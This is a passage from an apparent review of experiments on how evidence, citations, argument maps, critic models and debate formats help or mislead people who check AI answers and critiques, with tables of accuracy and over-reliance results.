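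Fok and Weld also show that the same format can help people check one claim but not another. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in an encyclopedia. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can stop there. If the AI says that a film review is favourable and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible. Similarly, a drawn path can show that an exit is reachable but not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld suggest that people would need to see the shortest path to every exit to check that. A critique that a program uses a slower method than necessary is hard to check for the same reason, because measuring the program alone does not show that a faster method exists.

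### Passages or an explanation

An AI that judges a factual claim can write a paragraph explaining its verdict or show people the sources and let them decide. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool other players. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims each, half of them true. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, which averaged 188 words each. A third saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, which gave the wrong verdict 22% of the time. A fourth saw two explanations by the same model, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

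| Support | Accuracy when the AI's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | not stated |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | not stated |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

The first, second and fourth rows use the same division of claims, although those groups did not see the single explanation. This makes the comparison fair, because claims that misled the AI may also have been harder for people.

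Overall, the explanation and the paragraphs led to almost the same accuracy, 74% and 73%, and the explanation took less than half the time. Reporting only those averages would have favoured the explanation and hidden the fact that, when it was wrong, its readers did worse than people with no help. They also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed when they needed to look more closely. They would have scored 78% overall if they had accepted every verdict.

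Giving people both the explanation and the paragraphs did not solve the problem. The fifth group took slightly longer than the group with paragraphs alone, so its members probably read them, but they got only 43% of the claims right when the explanation was wrong. They did better than the group with the explanation alone and worse than the group with the paragraphs alone, but with 16 people in a group, neither difference was clear. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that attaching the evidence to a persuasive explanation will undo the explanation's effect.

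The opposing explanations reduced over-reliance, but people got fewer claims right when the single explanation would have been correct. Many said they had picked the side that sounded stronger, which depends as much on the writing as on the facts. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The model's explanation for the claim repeated that rank, and its explanation against gave his rank as fifth. Both ranks were stated confidently, and a reader without a source could not tell which was right.

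Readers who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 called a claim false and then described events that made it true. Newer models make this kind of mistake less often, so the error rate in this experiment is out of date. The experiment still shows how people responded when a fluent explanation was wrong, but readers who relied on obvious contradictions would presumably catch fewer of a better model's mistakes.

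### Links and citations

Readers can see a citation at a glance, but it helps them check a claim only if they open it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations separately and together. In August 2024, they gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, though the participants did not know the proportion. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

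The researchers had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, write the explanations, asking it to justify either the right answer or the wrong one. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each answer with links had three at the end, all to real and relevant pages. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search the web themselves.

| Support | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Minutes, AI right | Minutes, AI wrong |
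|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, which is what better checking should produce. But people with links still accepted 68% of the wrong answers.

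The format that leads to the most correct decisions depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way whatever its accuracy, links alone would be best only when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate AI, adding the explanation would lead to more correct decisions overall because people would reject fewer correct answers, even though they would also miss more wrong ones.

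Most participants never opened a link (189 of 308), and only 45 opened at least one on all four questions that offered them. People who opened a link took about twice as long, 2.1 minutes against 1.1. When the AI was wrong, most of them still gave the wrong answer, but they were right more often (37.0% of the time) than people who had links and did not open any (24.2%). The links may not account for the whole gap, because people who choose to open a source may be more careful in other ways.

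Links also made answers look better. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the justification for a wrong answer at 2.8 when it came alone and 3.9 when it came with links. Several participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against the AI because it gave none. These participants were reacting to the format rather than checking the answer. The links do not seem to have made people accept more wrong answers in this experiment, since people who left them unopened did slightly better on wrong answers than people who had no links to open (24.2% against 19.5%). But all the links were genuine, and Kim and colleagues warn that broken or invented ones could make a wrong answer more convincing. Most of their participants never clicked a link, so they would not have discovered the problem.

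Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Because only three questions had inconsistent explanations, some of this difference may come from the questions themselves. It is more striking that people agreed so often even when the explanation contradicted itself. Rough division was enough to expose the Brazil error, but nobody had pointed it out to them. A good critique would quote the two figures side by side, so that the overseer wouldn't have to search for the contradiction in evidence already on the page.

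### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people checking sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot. This task is closer to judging critiques than those in the other experiments, because an AI that calls someone else's sentence inaccurate is criticizing it. But the accuracy scores combine cases in which the AI wrongly called a sentence inaccurate with cases in which it missed an error, so they do not show how often people accepted a false critique.

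The AI fact-checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, wrote a short argument about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an individual human rater. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

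The main experiment used those 280 sentences and ten groups, with an average of 72 people in each. Nine groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and the tenth saw none of it. All ten could search the web.

| Support | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
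| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is derived from the other two figures in its row.) With the reasoning and verdicts, people did very well when the AI was right but much worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations was the one form of support that improved on unaided performance when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Showing the overall verdict with the AI's confidence, but no evidence or reasoning, also produced over-reliance, even though the screen warned that the verdict could be wrong. Showing the verdict alone had an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

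The quotations may have done no harm partly because they were often correct even when the verdict was wrong. An AI can find the right passage and misread it, and a person who sees only the passage can then read it correctly. Software had also confirmed that each quotation matched the search results word for word, so people didn't have to check this themselves. Such software would not stop a critic from choosing accurate but misleading quotations. The fact-checker was not trying to mislead anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about a critic that is.

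The experiment also gives some indirect evidence on how precisely a critic should cite. People who saw the search results without the selected quotations scored 68.7%, barely better than people with no help. Adding the quotations raised the score to 73.3%, although the difference was not significant. Every form of support slowed people down, and search results without quotations slowed them the most. Pointing to the relevant sentence seems to help more than providing a longer list of material, just as a drawn path helped more than a list of directions.

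In another group, the AI argued both for and against the accuracy of each sentence. As in the experiment by Si and colleagues, this avoided over-reliance, but the group's overall score was 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups. The two arguments were twice as long as the next longest form of support, and people may have ignored them.

A bonus did not help raters as it had in the mazes. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Without AI support, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than raters with a bonus and no support. The maze bonus paid for each maze, while this one paid for passing a threshold, which may explain some of the difference. Extra effort may also help more with following a path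 than with finding the flaw in a plausible argument.

Jain and colleagues then used the AI's verdicts for the sentences where it was confident and the majority vote of people shown quotations for the rest. This was 91.3% accurate on the full set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no help. People improved the result because they judged only cases where they were more accurate than the AI, and because the quotations did not lead them to abandon correct judgments. However, the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

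In a later round, with about 470 people in each group, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. The raters had more practice by then and scored 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences without help. The AI's full output, with its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered the score to 70.0%. An experienced code reviewer may therefore gain nothing from a format that helps beginners, and may do worse with one that supplies the conclusion.

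## Experiments on argument maps and step-by-step displays

The drawn path in the maze experiments helped because people could check it by looking. Argument maps apply the same idea to reasoning by showing which statements in a critique depend on which. An overseer can then see where the critique might fail, even though the map adds no evidence.

### Building a map

Suppose a newspaper reports that speed cameras made a road safer, because accidents fell from 40 to 30 in the year after the council installed them. A critic replies: "The article hasn't shown that the cameras caused the drop. A bypass opened that year and took a quarter of the traffic off the road. Then again, another road nearby lost just as much traffic and had as many accidents as before."

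To map this, the critic puts the main claim at the top and the stated reason beneath it. The critic then asks what else has to be true for the reason to support the claim, and attaches each objection to the statement it attacks:

```
The article has not shown that the cameras reduced accidents.
  BECAUSE
    - Traffic on the road fell by a quarter in the same year.
    - [unstated] A quarter less traffic could by itself mean
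      a quarter fewer accidents.
        HOWEVER
          - A nearby road lost as much traffic and had as many
            accidents as before.
```

The layout follows conventions that Cullen, Fan and colleagues taught to students at Princeton University (*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, 2018). Their software puts each statement in its own box, marks reasons with a green bracket and objections with a red one, and gives unstated assumptions a dashed border.

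The two statements under "because" share a bracket because neither supports the claim on its own. If the cameras had also been out of order for half the year, that would be a separate reason with its own bracket, since it would count against the article whatever had happened to the traffic. An overseer who refutes one statement in a shared bracket defeats that whole reason but does not affect reasons in other brackets.

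In the critic's paragraph, the sentence about the nearby road reads like an afterthought. The map shows that it is an objection to the hidden assumption and that nobody disputes the traffic figure. This narrows the overseer's question to whether less traffic explains the drop in accidents. Answering that still takes accident records, which the map does not supply.

Finding and mapping the argument in even a short text can be surprisingly hard for philosophers, according to van Gelder's *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015). In their maps, the Princeton students often split premises that belonged under one bracket into separate reasons, added premises the argument did not need, or left out important assumptions.

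### Weeks of practice

The best-known studies of argument mapping followed students who drew maps for a semester. They tested whether this practice improved the students' reasoning, not whether a map helps someone who has just received one.

At the University of Melbourne, students in an argument mapping course took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test before and after it. Their scores rose by about 20%, or 0.87 standard deviations, but the studies had no control group. Van Gelder later pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester courses and found an average gain of about 0.7 standard deviations, or 0.85 for the 15 most intensive courses. Other researchers pooled studies and estimated gains of 0.11 for an ordinary semester at college and 0.34 for critical thinking courses in general. The gains from mapping look much larger, but these comparisons involve different students and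 different tests. Van Gelder acknowledged that nobody had run a large randomised trial.

The Princeton study had a control group, but students were not randomly assigned to it. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped passages from philosophy papers for at least ten hours a week, including classes and homework. The researchers recruited 56 control students, who took other courses, mainly from those who had wanted a place in the seminar. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the control students by 0.5. The seminar students had started with lower scores, and after adjusting for that, Cullen and colleagues estimated their advantage at about 1.5 questions.

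A grader also marked essays without knowing who had written them. The 15 essays from seminar students averaged 7.5 out of 9 for understanding the arguments, compared with 5.8 for 44 essays from an introductory lecture course.

The control students had no training in analysing arguments and did not get the seminar's weekly written feedback, so Cullen and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from the maps. They also give a reason to discount the larger gains in earlier studies, most of which used the California test. When students in other studies took both tests, their gains on the LSAT questions were a third as large as their gains on the California test.

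Even if the maps caused all of the Princeton students' improvement, the students practised for about 120 hours to achieve it. That much practice might be worthwhile for someone who reviews critiques for a living, but an occasional overseer will read a map with little or no training.

### Reading a map that someone else drew

Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010), in *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, gave students ten minutes to study an argument that computers can think. Some read it as prose and others as a map, in colour or in black and white, with either 30 or 50 statements. Those who studied a map remembered more of the argument, whatever its size and colour. The students also took a comprehension test, but the researchers mention no advantage for maps on it in their later summary of the study.

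That summary appears in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013), which reports three further experiments comparing maps with plain text, outlines and summaries. Both reading and drawing a map improved immediate recall. The experiments also measured delayed recall and comprehension, but the abstract does not report a gain in either.

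The memory test may have favoured the maps. Students saw statements from the argument, each followed by "because" or "but", and had to supply the missing reason or objection. Argument maps label their links with the same words, so the map readers had studied the material in a format close to the test's. In the comprehension test, students decided whether each of 12 statements was a reason for or an objection to the main claim. Neither test required them to judge whether the argument was any good. Someone could remember every box in the speed-camera map without questioning whether accidents on the nearby road had really stayed the same.

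### The same reasoning as text and as a graph

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, tested whether argument maps help people judge an AI's reasoning. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write out the reasoning for an answer as a map, then convert the map into text with headings and bullet points. Both formats therefore contained the same statements, but the boxes in the map showed short labels, and readers had to hover over a box to see the full sentence.

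The 204 participants, all in the United States, each saw one format and one kind of problem. The verbal problems were logic puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. In the visual problems, participants saw a grid of shapes with one missing and chose the shape that completed the pattern. Each person did 15 problems, ten of them hard. For each problem, they gave an answer, read the AI's reasoning and could then change their answer. The reasoning led to a wrong answer in five problems, four of them hard.

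The table shows how results with the graph differed from results with the text, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Verbal, all | Verbal, hard | Visual, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong reasoning | −14.4 | −19.9 | no clear change |
| Rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Rejected right reasoning | no clear change | no clear change | +18.6 |
| Accepted right reasoning or rejected wrong reasoning | no clear change | +5.7 (p = 0.064) | −16.5 |

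The graph cut over-reliance by about 20 points on hard verbal problems but made no difference on easy ones, much as the drawn path made none in small mazes. The overall improvement on hard problems was only 5.7 points and not quite significant. Four of the ten hard problems had wrong reasoning, so a 20-point drop in over-reliance should have produced an overall improvement of 8 points. The shortfall suggests that people with the graph also rejected correct reasoning about 4 points more often, so some of the benefit may have come from people being more suspicious of all reasoning.

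On visual problems the graph did harm, even when the problems were easy. People rejected more right reasoning and corrected fewer wrong answers.

The kinds of mistakes the AI made may explain the reversal. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues examined 60 pieces of the AI's reasoning that led to wrong answers. In the logic puzzles, the AI most often drew a false conclusion from true statements, while in the visual puzzles it more often described the shapes wrongly. A graph can expose a bad inference because it shows which statements should support the conclusion. To catch a wrong description, people have to check the picture, and the graph did not show them where to look. Several participants asked for highlighting on the images, including 12 of the 44 text readers whose comments the researchers analysed.

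People also spent less time on each visual problem with the graph (28.2 seconds) than with the text (36.7 seconds). Wang and colleagues suggest that the tidy structure made people feel they understood the problem, and that this feeling replaced checking. On verbal problems the two formats took about equally long, so the graph improved checking without making it faster.

The benefit also depended on the reader. Participants filled in a short questionnaire on "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The graph cut over-reliance on verbal problems by 19.5 points among those who scored above the median, but made no reliable difference among the rest. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its value, since people who enjoy thinking should mind the effort less.

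But keener thinkers also became more likely to reject correct reasoning when they had the graph. Across both kinds of problem, over-reliance fell by about a further 14 points and under-reliance rose by about a further 7 for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between need for cognition and the graph's effect on the overall rate of correct decisions. The graph seems to have made these readers more critical of all the reasoning, especially the incorrect reasoning.

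### Finding the wrong step in a solution

An overseer who knows that a solution is wrong may still need to find the error. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 undergraduates to check four- to seven-step solutions to school maths problems and name the step that contained the error. One group read plain text. The second saw highlighted text that appeared one step at a time, the third saw lines resembling computer code, and the fourth saw a graph with numbers in boxes and lines showing the calculations that connected them.

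| Format | Judged correctly | Exact step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. No two formats differed significantly in time.

The first column is weak evidence, because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A participant who clicked "incorrect" every time without reading would have scored 90%, higher than any group's score. A format could therefore have raised the score just by making people more suspicious. The experiment could hardly detect this, because each participant saw only one correct solution, which gives about 31 judgements of correct solutions per format. If people wrongly rejected correct solutions 20% of the time, the observed rate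 in a group that small could easily be anywhere from 6% to 34%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, and explain that they wanted to cover nine types of error and thought that adding nine correct solutions to balance them would tire participants.

The second column is more convincing. A person guessing among four to seven steps would pick the right one 14% to 25% of the time, so suspicion alone cannot produce a score of 85.2%. But it is unclear whether the column covers all the wrong solutions or only those that participants marked as incorrect. If it covers only the marked ones, people who missed the subtle errors altogether would not have lowered the score.

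The paper's statistics also contain mistakes. It reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for the overall differences in judging solutions, finding steps and time taken. Three separate sets of measurements would almost never produce identical figures. The result for time is especially doubtful because the averages differ by at most 7 seconds, while individual times have a standard deviation of around 40. The comparisons between pairs of formats have their own figures, but one of them, a Mann–Whitney U of 300.8, is impossible because U can only be a whole number or end in .5. The pattern in the averages is still informative, but the exact p-values deserve little weight.

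The results do not show that graphs are better than the other interactive formats, because the differences among the three were not significant. All three also had colour-coded numbers and a summary of the problem, which the plain text lacked, and these could account for much of the improvement. Wang and colleagues matched their text and graph much more closely, so their experiment is a better test of the effect of drawing the reasoning as a graph.

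The participants had all taken a maths course beyond high-school level, so they could probably have solved these problems themselves. Like the people in the large mazes, they mainly needed to save effort. Someone who couldn't do the arithmetic might not benefit from seeing it in boxes.

### Formats people like and formats that help

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to the format that served them less well. On verbal problems, where the graph helped, its users rated it lower than text users rated the text, by 0.76 points for satisfaction and 0.72 for ease of use on a scale from 1 to 7. On visual problems, where the graph did harm, its users rated it higher than text users rated the text, by 0.74 points for satisfaction, 0.68 for helpfulness and 0.99 for engagement, although they also found it more mentally demanding. Each person used only one format, so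 these figures compare the ratings of separate groups, not individual preferences between the two.

The graph may have done worse on the verbal problems because it exposed the AI's mistakes, which can make the whole system look worse than if they were hidden. Among graph users, 22.8% linked their confidence in the design to whether the AI reasoned correctly on the verbal problems, compared with 5.9% on the visual problems. One user wrote that after seeing the AI go wrong, "I didn't trust the AI to give me a correct answer."

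Users' ratings of a format are a poor guide to how well it supports checking. When Wang and colleagues compared text with graphs, users were more satisfied with text for the logic puzzles and with graphs for the visual ones, but in each case the other format supported checking better. Ratings matched performance more closely in the maths experiment, where participants were most accurate and most satisfied with the graph, though they were keenest to study maths with the highlighted text.

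### Checking the map itself

An overseer who reads an argument map instead of the original critique depends on whoever drew the map. If the map misstates the critique, the overseer may carefully check an argument the critic didn't make. AI systems increasingly draw these maps, and other AI systems often check them.

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared an AI reviewer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a program that applies fixed rules. They took human-made argument maps of 112 short texts and planted 404 defects in copies of them, such as a link to a box that did not exist or a circle of statements that supported one another. The AI reviewer examined every map three times.

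| | Rule-based program | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found at least once, by type | 100% | 96% to 100% |
| Correct maps it objected to | 0 of 112 | 11 of 112 |
| Changed its verdict on an identical correct map | never | 6.2% of maps |
| Typical time per map | 0.001 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

The program's perfect scores were guaranteed, because the planted defects broke exactly the rules it applied. The AI reviewer's results are more useful. It found almost all the defects but raised false objections to about one correct map in ten. It had particular trouble with exceptions, sometimes treating a statement that blocks an argument as one that supports it. The maps had only three to ten statements each, and the AI might miss more defects in larger ones.

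These defects were all faults of form, and a well-formed map can still misrepresent the text. If someone moved the objection about the nearby road to attack the traffic figure, every link would still lead to a real box and no statements would run in a circle. The map would pass, but the overseer would check the wrong fact. One of the program's rules requires every statement in the map to appear in the source text. That catches invented quotations, but a hidden assumption is by definition missing from the source, so the rule cannot show whether the map states it fairly. Bąba and Chudziak leave questions of meaning to AI reviewers and, where those remain uncertain, to people, but they did not measure how well either would do. At Princeton, three instructors helped each class of 15 students with their maps, and van Gelder notes that people who can give good feedback on mapping are scarce.

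*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this kind of checking easier. An AI extracts claims, evidence and assumptions from a set of documents, and each appears in a box that links to the passage it came from. The AI can suggest additions to an argument, but a person has to approve them. The system also labels assumptions that no document states.

In one demonstration, a researcher uses the system to ask whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The map shows sixteen pieces of evidence in favour and four against. When the researcher sorts them by source, twelve of the sixteen turn out to come from studies of mice. The argument therefore assumes that results in mice carry over to people. No paper states this assumption, so the system marks it as inferred. The researcher can see which assumption to question, but has no passage to consult and needs knowledge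 of the field to judge it.

Vink and colleagues showed the system to four professionals in guided sessions of about an hour. They did not compare it with reading the documents as text, so the sessions do not show whether it makes checking faster or more accurate. One participant, a data analyst, was wary of a ready-made structure because sorting through documents was also "my way of learning to understand those documents".

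## Experiments in which people judge with the help of critics or debaters

Most of the experiments so far gave people reasons to accept an answer. Others gave people critiques of an answer, or a debate between two sides, which is closer to an overseer's real task. The judges in these experiments needed help for different reasons. A judge with 90 seconds to read a 5,000-word story lacks access to the text, and a well-chosen quotation can supply what is missing. A quotation does little for a judge who lacks expertise, such as the mathematics needed to follow a proof.

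### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader can confirm this from the story's closing words, which refer to the king as "Minecraft Steve".

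Paid contractors listed as many faults as they could in summaries of texts that were very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with one click and then edit. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more faults in about the same time. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

A longer list could mean that people were accepting bad critiques. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had writers plant a flaw in some summaries and then judge the critiques that other people submitted.

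| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without the model's critiques | With them |
|---|---|---|
| People who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Submitted critiques that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so people were not accepting whatever the model offered. But because they submitted more critiques, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary (derived from the last two rows). The next reader therefore has more valid critiques to act on and more invalid ones to reject.

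The largest increases were in minor faults and omissions, though people also found more serious ones. With critiques, people found a fault in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without them, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra faults were nitpicks.

They also tested a change of format, in which a retrained model attached quotations to its critiques. Clicking on a critique highlighted the quoted words in the text, and buttons let the reader jump to them. The quotations didn't help people find more faults, but people finished a little under a minute sooner on a task that took about six minutes. Highlighting the longest strings of words that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time. People seem to have saved time because they knew where to look, which the critique's own wording often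 revealed.

These contractors had the whole text and could understand it, so they lacked time and attention, not expertise. But finding more faults did not clearly lead to better decisions. In an earlier trial, people compared summaries with the help of critiques. Critiques written by other people made a significant difference, but the model's critiques produced only small improvements that could have been due to chance.

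### Comments on code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied a harder task, code review. They trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to review programs written by ChatGPT. Its critiques consisted of comments, each placed below the lines of code it quoted.

One program was supposed to open files only inside the folder `/safedir`. It checked that the file's path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT objected to this check because a folder with a similar name would pass. A reader can confirm this by thinking of a folder called `/safedir2`. CriticGPT also objected that the program opened files only for reading, which "could create unintended vulnerabilities". This comment looks like the first on the screen, but it doesn't lead to an example that settles whether it is right. McAleese and colleagues consider all of CriticGPT's comments on this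 program overstated except the first.

The contractors who reviewed the programs had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each one. They could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had planted. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people working alone wrote fewer comments, but some also lacked expertise, such as knowledge of a particular software library.

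Other contractors compared critiques without knowing their source. On programs with bugs that a person had already caught, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. They preferred critiques that people wrote with CriticGPT's help to those that people wrote alone 60.4% of the time.

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its draft critique. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, but still more of both than critiques by people working alone. The contractors were therefore checking some of the comments, though they still left in some false ones.

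Finding more bugs also meant inventing more. For each program, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest score:

score = predicted quality + bonus × number of quoted passages

A model trained on human ratings predicted the quality of the critiques. CriticGPT's critiques averaged two comments with a small bonus and five with a large one. The longer critiques were more thorough but contained more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would serve overseers best.

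Whether a longer critique is worthwhile depends partly on how long it takes to check. Suppose each comment takes six minutes to check and a short critique has two comments, one of them correct. An overseer confirms one fault in 12 minutes. If the longer version has five comments and two are correct, checking them all takes 30 minutes, so confirming the second fault takes an extra 18 minutes. That may be worthwhile if the fault is a security hole, but not if it is a badly named variable.

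CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people looked at the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it should, because people re-examined only the answers it had flagged, and there was no answer key to show which of their changes were right. But people did not defer to the critic completely, since in the other 76% of cases they saw no problem that serious.

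McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors a task with a known right answer. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a difficult programming problem, only one of which passed all its tests. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices, mainly because an early version of the critic could not find the bugs. No format can make a bug easy to check if the critic has not found it. The contractors were also not allowed to run the code, so they could not have tried a failing test, which is the kind of evidence that would have helped most.

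Today's models are far better at finding bugs, so CriticGPT's error rates are out of date. How overseers handle critiques may have changed less. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied five pairings of a stronger AI model with a weaker one as the judge. A critic helped in the three pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once it had a critic's opinion to read. People may react differently, but Omar, who accepts critiques because the critic seems competent, would behave much like the judges in those two pairings.

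### Short debates about a story

A debate gives the overseer the reply to a critique as well as the critique itself. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a very short form of debate. The questions were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Each wrote up to 500 characters and picked one to three quotations from the story. A writer earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer.

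The 194 judges were crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the story. The task had three versions: the story alone, the story with quotations, and the story with quotations and arguments. Clicking on a quotation took the judges to its place in the story. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments. The quotations also cut the median time from 69 seconds to 54, while adding the arguments raised it to 57.

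Judges who said in a later survey that they had read the quotations had been more accurate than those who had not. Reading the arguments made no such difference, and a quarter of respondents said they mistrusted the arguments. These judges were able to read the stories but did not have time.

One possible reason for the failure was that the two writers never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each decision. They also tested 32 judges in a trial round and kept the best 16. Judges could abstain, and in part of the experiment the payments strongly encouraged abstaining when unsure.

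| Judgments after the second round | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encouragement to abstain, quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| The same, with both rounds of argument | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong encouragement to abstain, quotations only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| The same, with both rounds of argument | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either payment scheme. With at most 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but judges were right slightly less often with the arguments than without them.

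One debate suggests why a genuine quotation can fail to settle a question. The judge had to identify the main concern of a spaceship that has captured some people. The correct answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. In the story, the ship pleads with a passenger not to get hurt because its masters would be displeased. Both writers quoted this line, which fits either answer.

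The counter-argument to the wrong answer included the claim that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which a judge could confirm only by searching the whole story. It also included a more useful quotation, in which the ship says that its masters merely wish to "question and examine" the passengers. That line does not fit bounty hunters well, so the judge can draw a conclusion from it without reading further.

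### When the judge cannot see the story

Two later studies used the same collection of stories and got better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate over several rounds in front of a judge who had not read the story and saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in "consultancy", where a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

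Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters, and software marked which of their quotations matched the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading the debates, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. In both studies, as in those by Parrish and colleagues, the judges were able to understand the story but lacked access to it.

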